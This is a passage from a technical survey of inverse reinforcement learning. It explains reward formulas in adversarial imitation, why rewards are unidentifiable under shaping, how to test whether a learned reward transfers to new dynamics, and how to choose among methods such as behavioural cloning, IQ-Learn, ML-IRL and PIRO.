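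In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have paid too little attention to the formula that converts the discriminator's output into a reward. Let ℓ be the discriminator's log odds that a state-action pair came from the expert. For an ideal ordinary discriminator, ℓ is the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's visit frequency to the policy's. The next table shows the rewards that four published formulas give a pair that the expert visits about 20 times less often than the policy (ℓ = −3), equally often (ℓ = 0) and about 20 times more often (ℓ = 3).

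| Method | Reward formula | ℓ = −3 | ℓ = 0 | ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | ℓ | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| GAIL | log(1 + exp(ℓ)) | 0.05 | 0.69 | 3.05 |
| GAIL-heuristic | −log(1 + exp(−ℓ)) | −3.05 | −0.69 | −0.05 |
| FAIRL | −ℓ exp(ℓ) | 0.15 | 0 | −60 |

The GAIL formula mainly rewards visits to pairs the policy visits too rarely, while the heuristic version mainly penalises visits to pairs the policy visits too often. FAIRL gives a small reward where the policy's frequency slightly exceeds the expert's and a huge penalty where the expert's is much higher, so a single step can outweigh hundreds of others.

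The sign of the reward matters when runs can end early. GAIL's formula is always positive, so a policy can collect more reward just by prolonging the run. The heuristic formula is always negative, so it rewards ending the run quickly. Gleave and Toyer cite an experiment in which a simulated hopping robot learned apparently competent behaviour when it received the same positive reward for every step before it fell. A good score on such a task may show little about the learned reward, so they recommend tests in which all runs have the same length.

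Chirra and colleagues used a language model to generate new reward formulas by combining and modifying existing ones. They trained a policy with each candidate and kept the formulas whose policies came closest to the expert's behaviour. The best formula outperformed all four in the table on tasks not used in the search, and it also worked with a different policy optimiser. It lacks the theoretical link to a divergence between the two distributions, so it has no convergence guarantee.

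The discriminator's loss can settle even when training has not succeeded. In the *KlaskTron-IL* experiment, the loss settled at about 0.68 and the accuracy at 55 to 60%, close to the average loss of 0.69 (log 2) and accuracy of 50% that pure guessing gives. Figures like these can arise because the policy almost matches the expert or because the discriminator is too weak to notice important differences. This discriminator saw only single moments of the game, without any history. Watching the policy play or scoring it on the true task can distinguish the two cases.

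## Checking whether the learned cost holds in new conditions

A policy can match the expert in training even if the learned cost is wrong, because many costs lead to the same behaviour. The errors appear when conditions change, for instance when a wall moves or a robot loses the use of a leg. Research on this problem mostly uses rewards instead of costs.

### Rewards that fit the same demonstrations

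Adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change the trajectory probabilities if all runs have the same length, because it multiplies every trajectory's weight and Z by the same factor. It can change them if runs can end early.

Demonstrations determine the scale of the reward only if the engineer knows how noisy the expert is. Under the maximum entropy model, an expert who chooses the better of two options 73% of the time values it 1 unit more than the other. An expert with ten times as much noise who values it 10 units more would choose it just as often. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lists constant rewards and rescaling as two sources of ambiguity. A third is that the observed behaviour may be optimal under two quite different rewards.

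*Reward shaping* is harder to spot. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that the optimal policy stays the same when the reward changes to

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s′ is the next state, Φ is any function of the state, called a potential, and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that multiplies the weight of each successive step. Over a run of T steps, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state s₀, and the first term is negligible if the run is long and γ is below 1, or zero if Φ is zero at the end. The added terms therefore change every policy's total by the same amount. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added term has this property under all dynamics.

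For one fixed environment, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch list all the rewards that fit a given policy in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Under the maximum causal entropy model with a noise level of 1, they are

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where v can be any function of the state. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the action probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves one free number per state, even with unlimited demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to much more general state and action spaces, where the reward can also take any value on events that never occur under the expert's policy.

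### A reward that fails when a transition changes

Fu and colleagues give an example with three states. From state S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and both A and B lead back to S. The true reward is +1 in A and −1 in B. Shaping it with Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = −1 and γ = 1 moves the reward one step earlier.

| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| S, action a | 0 | +1 |
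| S, action b | 0 | −1 |
| A | +1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 0 |

Under either reward, a loop through A earns 1 and a loop through B earns −1, so the maximum causal entropy policy for a single loop takes action a 88% of the time.

Now suppose the dynamics change so that action a leads to B and action b leads to A. A policy trained on the true reward switches to action b, but one trained on the shaped reward still takes action a 88% of the time, and so usually ends up in B.

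The shaped reward fails because it is given for the action rather than for arriving in A. If it gave +1 for arriving in A, whichever action led there, the change would do no harm. Shaping in the form given by Ng and colleagues is safe under any dynamics because it depends on the actual next state. A shaped reward that takes only the state and action as input can fail in new conditions because the next state from the training environment is built into it.

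The step-level classifier, AIRL, learns this kind of reward because its f converges to the advantage, log π(a | s). In the example, f is −0.13 for action a and −2.13 for action b. In states A and B, f is log 1 = 0 because each has only one action. Since f does not encode that A is better than B, it is still higher for a after the swap.

### A state-only reward with a separate shaping term

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to split f into two networks:

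f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The network g represents the reward and takes only the current state as input. The network h models the shaping. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the optimal value of a state. This has the same form as f, with g in place of r and h in place of V, so g can learn the true reward while h learns V. After training, the engineer keeps g and discards h.

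Fu and colleagues call a reward *disentangled* if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. They prove that a state-only reward is disentangled for all dynamics if it gives the right policy in training, the true reward is also state-only, and the training dynamics are *decomposable*. Dynamics are decomposable if chains of links connect all the states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

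The proof uses the fact that two rewards with the same policy differ by γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) for some potential Φ. If both rewards are state-only, this difference cannot depend on the action, so Fu and colleagues conclude that all the states reachable from s in one step have the same potential. Because chains of links connect all the states, the potential is the same everywhere, and the two rewards can differ only by a constant.

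Their other theorem is the converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. As printed, it also covers rewards that depend on the next state, but it is false for those. The shaped reward of Ng and colleagues is a counterexample, since it depends on s′ and still gives the right policy under any dynamics. The theorem holds for rewards that depend only on the state and action, because "all dynamics" includes the case where actions have no effect. In that case, a state-only true reward makes the expert indifferent between actions, so the learned reward has to be the same for all of them.

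### The transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested the remedy on small random problems with 16 states, four actions and random transition probabilities. Any action taken in one particular state earned a reward of 1. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, while AIRL with a state-action reward recovered a shaped advantage. The researchers then replaced the transition probabilities and trained new policies on each learned reward. Policies trained on the state-only reward were optimal, but those trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

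In a larger experiment, a point had to reach a goal in a maze where a wall forced it to go around on the left in training and on the right in testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The state-action rewards encouraged the point to repeat its old path, which the wall now blocked. A GAIL policy transferred without retraining scored −29.9, and the whole-trajectory classifier scored −40.2 with a state-action reward and −41.8 with a state-only one.

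The hardest test used the four-legged robot with its two front legs shrunken and disabled. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, a gait that no demonstration contained. Its score was 41% of that of a policy trained on the true reward. The whole-trajectory classifier scored about −44 whether or not its reward was restricted to states, so the restriction does not help if the method fails to learn a good reward.

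These results support the theory, but the continuous tasks do not isolate the effect of the shaping term. In those tasks, AIRL's reward g was a linear function, while the whole-trajectory classifier used a two-layer network. A linear reward is less able to overfit the training data, so some of the gain may come from its simplicity.

### Where the remedy fails

Some experts care about how they act as well as where they end up. Suppose a gentle push and a hard push both move the peg to the same position at the same speed, and the expert prefers the gentle one because it uses less energy. A state-only g gives both pushes the same score because their current and next states are the same, so the fit cannot reproduce the preference.

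In the benchmarks without transfer, restricting AIRL to a state-only reward roughly halved its score on Half-Cheetah, to 891.9, and lowered it by 12% on Ant, to 1,089.3. These benchmarks usually penalise motor effort, which a state-only reward cannot represent directly, but that alone doesn't explain why the score fell so much more on Half-Cheetah.

In a small problem with known dynamics, one can check whether any state-only reward fits. Cao and colleagues show that such a reward exists only if a set of linear equations in the state values has a solution. There is one equation for each combination of state and action but only one unknown per state, so for most policies no solution exists. When there is none, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions small.

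The three-state example violates decomposability. A and B are linked because S leads to both, but no state leads to both S and A. A state-only reward of 2 in S, −1 in A and −3 in B therefore fits the expert as well as the true reward does, since a loop through A still earns 1 and a loop through B still earns −1. This reward still works after a and b are swapped, but it fails if the new environment also lets the robot stay in S. Staying earns 2 per step under the learned reward, while going back and forth to A earns an average of 0.5, so the robot would stay in S even though staying earns nothing under the true reward. If the expert had been able to stay in S during training, all three states would have been linked and the demonstrations would have ruled this reward out.

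Decomposability alone is not enough when the dynamics are random. All actions can then have the same expected potential even if the next states have different potentials. Fu and colleagues assume in their proof that this cannot happen. Suppose one action leads to state C and another leads to D or E with equal chances. If the potentials of C, D and E are 0, 1 and −1, both actions have an expected potential of 0. Cao and colleagues give the simpler example of a problem with only one possible action, where random transitions can link all the states but the expert has no choices we could learn from. They show that decomposability is enough if each state has as many actions with linearly independent effects as it has possible next states.

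### Learning from several environments

Watching the expert in a second environment can remove the ambiguity without requiring the reward to depend only on the state. In the three-state example, let x be the reward for taking action a minus the reward for taking action b, and let y be the reward in A minus the reward in B. Over a single loop, the log odds of a are x + y under the original dynamics and x − y after the swap. If the expert's log odds are 2 and −2, then x = 0 and y = 2, so the expert cares about the rooms and not the actions.

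Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Two environments with different dynamics or discount factors determine the reward up to a constant if they are *value-distinguishing*. This means that the equation

w(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ_s′ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

holds for all states and actions only when w or w̃ is constant. The tilde marks the other environment. In other words, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same shaped reward.

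The environments also have to differ enough. Suppose that in the second environment each action leads to its usual room 95% of the time and to the other room 5% of the time. The log odds there are x + 0.9y, so y is the difference between the two environments' log odds, divided by 0.1. An error of 0.1 in that difference causes an error of 1 in y. With the full swap, the same error would change y by only 0.05.

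Different discount factors can take the place of different dynamics, but only if the engineer knows the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tried every pair of discount factors on a fine grid for two experts in a toy problem. Each pair had exactly one reward, up to a constant, that reproduced both experts' behaviour, yet about 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

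The environment in which demonstrations are recorded also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same reward features but different layouts. A reward taught in the first grid works in both, but a reward taught only in the second can fail in the first, because the trajectories possible in the second do not separate the features well enough. An engineer who can choose where to record demonstrations should choose places where the expert faces varied trade-offs. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), a learner also varies the environment that another agent faces, but it recovers only the aspects of that agent's reward that matter for the learner's own strategy.

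A single environment can be enough to identify the reward if the expert has a known deadline. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) study experts who follow the maximum entropy model in deterministic environments where every state-action pair can eventually lead to every other. They prove that sufficiently long runs determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the environment is *aperiodic*, meaning that no number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. In the three-state example, every cycle has an even length, so the reward is not identifiable, but adding one action that stays in place would make it identifiable. For the same reason, they advise a neuroscientist who studies mice in a maze to let the mice stand still. They also provide a test for periodicity that runs in time proportional to the number of possible transitions.

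This does not contradict Cao and colleagues' formula, which leaves one number per state free, because that formula applies to experts without a deadline. On the last step before a deadline, future rewards no longer matter, so the expert's choices reveal immediate rewards directly. Earlier steps then reveal how those rewards compare across states. But the argument requires accurate action probabilities for each remaining number of steps, and twenty robot demonstrations are too few to estimate them accurately.

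### Experts who do not fit the noise model

All these results assume that the expert follows the model. People differ from it in detectable ways, and the resulting errors in the learned cost can stay hidden until conditions change. Suppose an expert chooses between a sure cost of 4 and a gamble that costs 0 or 6 with equal chances. The gamble has a lower average cost, but this expert dislikes risk and takes the sure option 73% of the time. The maximum causal entropy model fits this rate perfectly if the gamble has an average cost of 5, which means a cost of 10 for the bad outcome if the good one costs 0. If the expert later has to choose between a sure cost of 8 and the bad outcome for certain, the learned cost favours the 8, but the expert would prefer the bad outcome because it really costs 6.

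Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which departures from a model of the expert are harmless. They compared three models. The *optimality model* assumes the expert always takes a best action. The *Boltzmann-rational model* makes an action's probability proportional to exp(βQ*), where Q* is the action's value if all later actions are optimal and β sets the noise level. The third is the *maximum causal entropy model*.

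| Assumed model | Departures that preserve the ranking of all policies | Departures that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong noise level | Any expert who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong noise level | No simple description |

For example, an expert who takes the best of three actions 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time satisfies the loosest condition in the table. The Boltzmann-rational model identifies the best action but gives the other two the same value, even if one is nearly as good as the best and the other breaks the robot. This does no harm until a change in the dynamics makes the best action impossible and the robot has to choose between the other two.

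None of the three models guarantees the right optimal policies when the assumed discount factor or dynamics are wrong. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error in either would still lead to similar policies. But in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that even an arbitrarily small error in either can lead to a reward nearly unrelated to the true one.

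Shaping explains how a small error in the discount factor can have such a large effect. If the model assumes γ = 0.99, a fitted reward can contain shaping terms with a potential in the thousands, because these terms cancel exactly. If the expert's real discount factor is 0.98, a potential of 1,000 leaves an error of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 per step, which is much larger than a true reward of around 1. Similarly, if the model assumes that the peg never slips, the fit can assign any reward to slipping. With a reward of 100,000 and a real slipping rate of one in a thousand, slipping would add an average of 100 per step.

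The 2024 paper also shows that a small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward. An expert who values one option 0.01 more than another chooses it 50.25% of the time, while an expert with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. Telling them apart takes tens of thousands of choices. Requiring rewards to be large does not solve the problem, since a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping.

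These are worst-case results, and how much they matter depends on which rewards the method can produce. The discount-factor failures require a fitted reward with a huge shaping component, which a penalty on the reward's size would discourage. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of rewards may avoid some of their negative results if the set contains the true reward. The reversals require an expert who is nearly indifferent. A person inserting a peg is not indifferent between hitting and missing the hole, but may well be indifferent about the path the arm takes.

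Methods that sample runs from the real robot also avoid assuming transition probabilities. But the expert and the robot can still face different dynamics, because a person guiding the arm by hand feels different forces from those the motors produce.

If the reward is unrestricted, it may not transfer to new dynamics even when the model of the expert is correct. Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper shows that transfer to new starting states is guaranteed, given unlimited data and original runs that can reach every state. In the PR2 pouring task, a new cup position is a new starting state, so reward shaping is probably not why the new policy did so much worse than the jointly trained one.

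### Learning the expert's mistakes as well

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the noise model can't be learned as well as the cost from behaviour alone. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns rewards into actions. A driver who always takes the motorway may like speed and plan well, hate speed and systematically choose the worst route, or want nothing and take motorways out of habit. All three explanations predict the same driving.

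Preferring the simplest explanation does not help. A good planner with a reward and a bad planner with the opposite reward differ by only two minus signs, so they are almost equally simple. An accurate account of a person with ordinary biases may be more complicated than any of the three explanations, because it has to describe the biases.

The argument does not rule out inverse optimal control, which fixes the planner in advance and infers only the reward. It also assumes that behaviour is the only evidence. If an engineer knows the expert's goal in a few tasks, those tasks reveal how the expert plans, and the engineer can use that to infer goals in other tasks. In the peg task, the person obviously wanted the peg in the hole. Asking the person to compare two runs can also rule out the opposite reward. Subtler biases are harder to separate from preferences. If the expert in the three-state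 example has a habit of taking action a, and the habit raises that action's log odds by 1 in both environments, the two-environment calculation gives x = 1, as if the habit were a preference.

Richer models therefore need assumptions from outside the data. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model rewards as random and match the expert's whole distribution of returns instead of only the mean. Their policies can be risk-averse, which would help with the cautious expert above. But the researchers choose the risk measure before each run, so the method doesn't infer how cautious the expert is.

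### A testing procedure

The tests below go from the easiest condition to the hardest. All of them are possible in a simulator with a known true reward, but on a real robot, task success has to substitute for that reward.

1. Freeze the learned reward and train new policies from scratch in the training environment, using several random seeds. Score them on the task and not on the learned reward. If only some seeds succeed, the reward is hard to optimise or has errors that some policies find and exploit. Fu and colleagues warn that a reward can "forget" the signals it gave to earlier policies. They reduced the problem by keeping policy samples from the previous 20 iterations in the classifier's training data.

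2. Change the dynamics so that repeating the old actions fails. Moving a wall or disabling a joint works well, while a slightly heavier peg may not be enough. Train new policies with the same seeds, and compare them with the unchanged old policy and, in simulation, with policies trained on the true reward.

3. If the new policies fail, record a few demonstrations under the changed dynamics and fit one reward to both sets. If it fits both well, the original reward was probably ambiguous and the extra data have narrowed it down. If no single reward fits both, the model of the expert, the discount factor or the assumed dynamics are wrong, or the reward network is too restricted.

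4. Compare the learned reward with the true one under both the old and the new dynamics, using a distance that ignores shaping and scale.

Euclidean distance is unsuitable for the last test. A reward and a hundred times that reward are far apart but rank all policies identically, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate use a *STARC* distance instead. For each reward, they take all the versions that differ only by shaping or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average, choose the one with the smallest Euclidean length, and rescale it to length 1. The STARC distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two results. It is 0 exactly when the rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate argue against using EPIC, a well-known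 alternative, for this kind of analysis.

For a single loop of the three-state example with γ = 1, each reward can be written as a list of its values for action a, action b, A and B. The true reward is (0, 0, 1, −1) and the shaped reward is (1, −1, 0, 0).

| Dynamics | True reward, standardised | Shaped reward, standardised | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, a leads to A | (½, −½, ½, −½) | (½, −½, ½, −½) | 0 |
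| Swapped, a leads to B | (−½, ½, ½, −½) | (½, −½, −½, ½) | 1 |

The two rewards are equivalent under the training dynamics but exact opposites after the swap, so a distance computed only under the training dynamics would not have revealed the problem.

Computing the distance requires the dynamics, and in a large state space one can only approximate it from sampled transitions. When the true reward is unknown, one can instead fit two rewards to separate halves of the demonstrations and measure the distance between them under the new dynamics. A large distance means that the demonstrations do not determine the reward well enough for those conditions. A small distance is weaker evidence that the learned reward holds there, because both fits assume the same model of the expert and can be wrong in the same way.

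## Choosing a method for a given problem

Learning a cost function with a sampled estimate of the partition function is one of several ways to learn from demonstrations, and often not the easiest. Answering five questions in order narrows down the choice.

1. Does the user need the cost, or only a policy? If the task will stay as it was in the demonstrations, a policy is enough. Behavioural cloning, the direct copying of the expert's actions, is the cheapest way to get one, and generative adversarial imitation learning is the next thing to try if small errors add up. If the goal or the dynamics will change, the user needs a cost.
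2. Does the engineer know the dynamics? If so, and if a computer can list the states or plan through them quickly, exact computation or a planner is best because it has no sampling error.
3. Can the robot collect new trajectories? If not, soft-Q methods and the two-step estimators from econometrics can fit a reward to recordings alone. Guided cost learning and adversarial training need fresh runs.
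4. Can the engineer compute the policy's density? If so, importance weights can correct for an outdated sampler, and guided cost learning can reuse all its earlier runs. If not, the reward update has to compare plain averages over demonstrations and fresh samples, as maximum-likelihood methods do.
5. How long are the trajectories? Weights for whole trajectories work for a few dozen steps, or for about 100 if the sampler is very close to the model. Beyond that, methods that work step by step are safer.

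For the arm and peg, the dynamics are unknown, new runs are possible, the controller's density is available, and each run has 100 steps. If the real arm can make only about a hundred runs, guided cost learning is still a reasonable choice because its local models need so few runs. If a simulator can supply millions of steps, a maximum-likelihood method is probably better.

### Copying the expert's actions

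Behavioural cloning is ordinary supervised learning. It maximises the average of log π(a | s) over the recorded states and actions, so it needs no dynamics model, no robot time and no sum over trajectories.

Behavioral cloning trains a policy on the states the expert visited, but the policy's own actions can lead it to other states. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake in one step out of a thousand, and each mistake takes it to an unfamiliar state from which it cannot recover. On average, it spends about 5 steps off course in a run of 100 steps and about 19 in a run of 200, nearly four times as many. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) both cite this quadratic growth as a reason to infer a reward instead. This is a worst case, though, and if the policy can recover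 within a step or two, the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the run. In DAgger, another remedy, the expert labels the right action in the states that the learner reaches, but this requires the expert to stay available during training.

Behavioral cloning is a useful baseline even when it is unlikely to be good enough, because an engineer who skips it cannot tell whether it would have beaten methods such as GAIL or fallen far behind them. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues with one demonstration per task, cloning beat both GAIL and AIRL on Ant but scored less than a third as much as GAIL on Hopper.

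### Known dynamics and planners

Route planning suits methods that compute with known dynamics, because the map shows where each turn leads. Barnes and colleagues fitted the reward for a Google Maps system, on a road graph with 200 million states, without sampling trajectories to estimate Z.

The system needs a reward, not just a policy, because each destination requires a different policy. With S road segments and A turns at each, a table of policies for all destinations has about S²A entries, whereas a reward table has SA. Google can compute the reward of each segment once, store it and answer each request with a fast graph search.

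The fitting method, *receding horizon inverse planning*, combines a planner with the maximum entropy recursion:

1. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, to find the highest-reward route from each segment to the destination.
2. Starting from these values, run H steps of the softened recursion, which accounts for all alternatives and not only the best one.
3. Follow the resulting random policy for H steps from the demonstrated route, then follow the best route to the destination.
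4. Compare the segments visited with those in the demonstration, and adjust the reward by the difference.

This is the maximum entropy method when H is unlimited, and a maximum-margin method that compares the expert only with the best route when H = 0. With H set to ten steps, it had the highest accuracy and trained 70% faster than the full maximum entropy method. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may also weigh all the options only for the next stretch of road.

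A finite horizon also avoids the infinite values of Z that can arise in exact computation. On a road network, a driver can go round in circles, so the number of possible routes is infinite. Suppose a junction has one exit with zero cost and two loops back to the junction that each cost 1. Then Z = 1 + 2e⁻¹ + (2e⁻¹)² + …, which sums to about 3.8. If each loop costs only 0.5, each term is larger than the one before and Z is infinite. Barnes and colleagues saw large spikes in the maximum entropy loss when rewards came close to zero, and had to control them with careful initial values, learning rates and stopping rules.

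The reported improvement of 16 to 24% is relative to a hand-tuned baseline that used travel time plus penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the share of trips where the recommended route exactly matched the traveller's rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. The 24% improvement was for mopeds and scooters in a smaller test region.

Most of the gain came from the larger reward model rather than the new algorithm. In nine test cities, the ordinary maximum entropy method matched 45.2% of driving routes with a linear reward, 49.2% with a separate parameter for every road segment, and 50.1% when a neural network was added to those parameters. The new algorithm raised this to 50.3%. The separate parameters helped partly by correcting errors in the map. In Nottingham, the data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive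 reward for that segment. This improves recommendations in Nottingham but provides little information about drivers' preferences elsewhere.

Exact computation is also still common in small problems. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) separate the preferences of two kinds of expert on a 6 by 6 grid and infer which cells are off limits to both. They can recompute Z for each candidate constraint because the work grows only with the number of states times actions times time steps. Computing Z exactly removes sampling error, but the method still marked some permitted cells as forbidden because neither expert had visited them.

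### A finite set of candidates

Sometimes the engineer has a planner that proposes good trajectories but cannot sum over all of them. A self-driving car's planner, for example, may generate a few hundred smooth paths with different speeds and lane positions, and then use a cost to choose one. If the expert's path or a close match is in the set, the fit can treat the choice as a classification problem:

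p(τᵢ) = exp(−c(τᵢ)) / Σₖ exp(−c(τₖ)),

where the sum covers only the candidates. Its gradient is exact for that set, and no trajectory needs a sampling density.

The disadvantage of estimating the partition function from a planner's candidates is that the learned cost depends on which candidates the planner proposes. Suppose an expert overtakes half the time and stays in lane half the time, and the planner proposes ten nearly identical overtaking paths but only one path that stays in lane. The model can match the expert only if it assigns each overtaking path a cost log 10, or 2.3, higher than the cost of staying in lane, although the expert has no preference. Removing near-duplicates or dividing each candidate's weight by the local density of proposals would fix this. If the set contains no bad candidates, such as paths that collide, fitting the model does not push the cost of collisions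 up.

Demonstrations can also be modelled as choices between single actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) does this to infer how language-model agents value the states of a task. Each action leads to a known next state, so the probability of choosing an action depends on how the value of its next state compares with the others, and the normaliser is a sum over the available actions. With this simplification, the inferred value of a state does not separate its immediate reward from the value of what may follow.

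*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses fraudsters as the "experts" to generate realistic fraud for training detectors. A payment has too many possible combinations of card, device, amount and waiting time to list, so the program builds a finite list of candidates at each step. It takes some from changes that real fraudsters made in similar situations, which keeps the sequences plausible. It creates others by recombining the parts of a payment, which lets the policy try combinations absent from the data. A policy network then assigns probabilities to the candidates.

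### Fitting a reward without a discriminator

If the dynamics are unknown but the robot can practise, an engineer can maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations directly, without training a discriminator. The problem has two levels. The outer level chooses a reward r_θ, and the inner level finds the maximum causal entropy policy π_θ for it. According to Chen and colleagues, the log-likelihood of the expert's actions equals

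ℓ(θ) = E_expert[Σ r_θ(s, a)] − E[V_θ(s₀)],

where V_θ(s₀) is the softened value of the starting state: the best expected reward plus entropy obtainable from there. When the dynamics are deterministic and rewards undiscounted, V_θ(s₀) is exactly log Z. In the four-trajectory example at θ = 1, both are 0.42. Learning a value function can therefore take the place of estimating Z, and reinforcement learning algorithms learn value functions anyway.

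The gradient is the mean of ∇r_θ over the expert's behaviour minus its mean over π_θ. *Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning* (ML-IRL) alternates between one round of policy improvement and one small step along this gradient. It uses fresh samples without importance weights, so the policy must stay close to π_θ as the reward changes. If the policy in the four-trajectory example were still uniform at θ = 1, the estimated gradient of the loss would be 0.25 − 1.75 = −1.5, nearly seven times too large. ML-IRL therefore takes smaller reward steps over longer training runs. Its convergence proof assumes an exact policy at every round and guarantees the best possible likelihood only for linear rewards.

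#### Learning Q instead of the reward

Soft-Q methods such as *IQ-Learn* go further and remove the separate reward. They learn Q(s, a), the value of an action including everything that follows, and compute

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)),  r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)].

The policy is exp(Q − V), so one network supplies both the policy and the reward. The only normaliser is a sum over the actions in one state. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) extracts its reward from Q in this way. Computing the reward involves an average over next states, but with deterministic transitions there is only one next state, and it is known.

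This simplicity has a catch. With deterministic transitions and γ = 1, the objective without regularisation is

Σₜ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀), averaged over the demonstrations.

If the value after the last step is zero, regrouping the V terms gives Σₜ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)], which equals Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ), the objective of behavioural cloning. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove this equivalence for language models in *Beyond Imitation*. In such problems, anything IQ-Learn achieves beyond cloning must come from its penalty on the reward and its use of other data.

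Those additions can matter a lot. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, IQ-Learn scored 3,425 on Hopper, compared with 1,034 for cloning. But Q depends on the dynamics of the training environment, so the reward recovered from it may transfer badly to environments with different dynamics. Rawat and Rust also cite a result by Kang and colleagues that the method leaves Q undetermined in states the expert never visits.

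#### Trust region reward optimisation

Chen and colleagues' own method, *Trust Region Reward Optimization*, limits how much the reward can change in one update. With the old policy π_old held fixed, it defines

ℓ_old(θ) = E_expert[Σ r_θ] − (expected r_θ under π_old + entropy of π_old)

and chooses the new reward by

θ_new = argmax [ℓ_old(θ) − C · Δ(θ)],

where Δ(θ) is the largest change in reward for any state and action. The paper proves that the quantity in brackets is never above the true log-likelihood ℓ(θ) and equals it at the old reward. Raising it must therefore raise the likelihood. This gives the guarantee that the likelihood of the demonstrations never falls from one update to the next, provided that each policy is exactly optimal, the number of actions is finite and rewards are bounded.

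However, with the constant C printed in the paper, the update never changes the reward, which is why the likelihood never falls. If no reward changes by more than Δ, each of the two discounted averages in ℓ_old changes by at most Δ/(1 − γ), so ℓ_old can rise by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). C is at least 2|A|/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions, so the penalty always exceeds the gain. With four actions, γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the gain is at most 200Δ and the penalty is about 2.7 billion times Δ.

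Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large, and their practical algorithm, *Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization* (PIRO), replaces it with an adjustable coefficient. PIRO also measures the change in reward as the square root of the summed squared differences over sampled states and actions. The coefficient goes up when this change is well above a target and down when it is well below. Each round includes several policy updates and several reward steps. The guarantee no longer applies, so the evidence for PIRO is experimental. The table shows the average true reward over five runs.

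| Task | Expert | Cloning | IQ-Learn | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5926 | 1632 | 3590 | 5383 | 5967 |
| Humanoid | 5501 | 418 | 1848 | 5573 | 5955 |
| Walker2d | 5525 | 384 | 3023 | 4795 | 5644 |
| Hopper | 3633 | 1034 | 3425 | 3316 | 3362 |
| Half-Cheetah | 12266 | 221 | 3826 | 11873 | 12587 |

PIRO matched or exceeded the expert on every task except Hopper. ML-IRL was already close, so most of the advantage over GAIL and AIRL does not depend on the new update. The difference between PIRO and ML-IRL was much larger in three mazes for the four-legged robot. In the easiest, PIRO scored 25.7 and ML-IRL 4.2, with the expert at 35.6. On a pen-turning task with a robot hand, PIRO led with 254, but the expert scored 1,063.

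Both methods took 1.5 to 3 minutes per iteration, compared with 5 to 8 seconds for AIRL. In a simulator, they are often worth the extra time. On a real robot, the number of runs matters more, and Chen and colleagues name the need for fresh runs as a limitation.

### Estimators from econometrics

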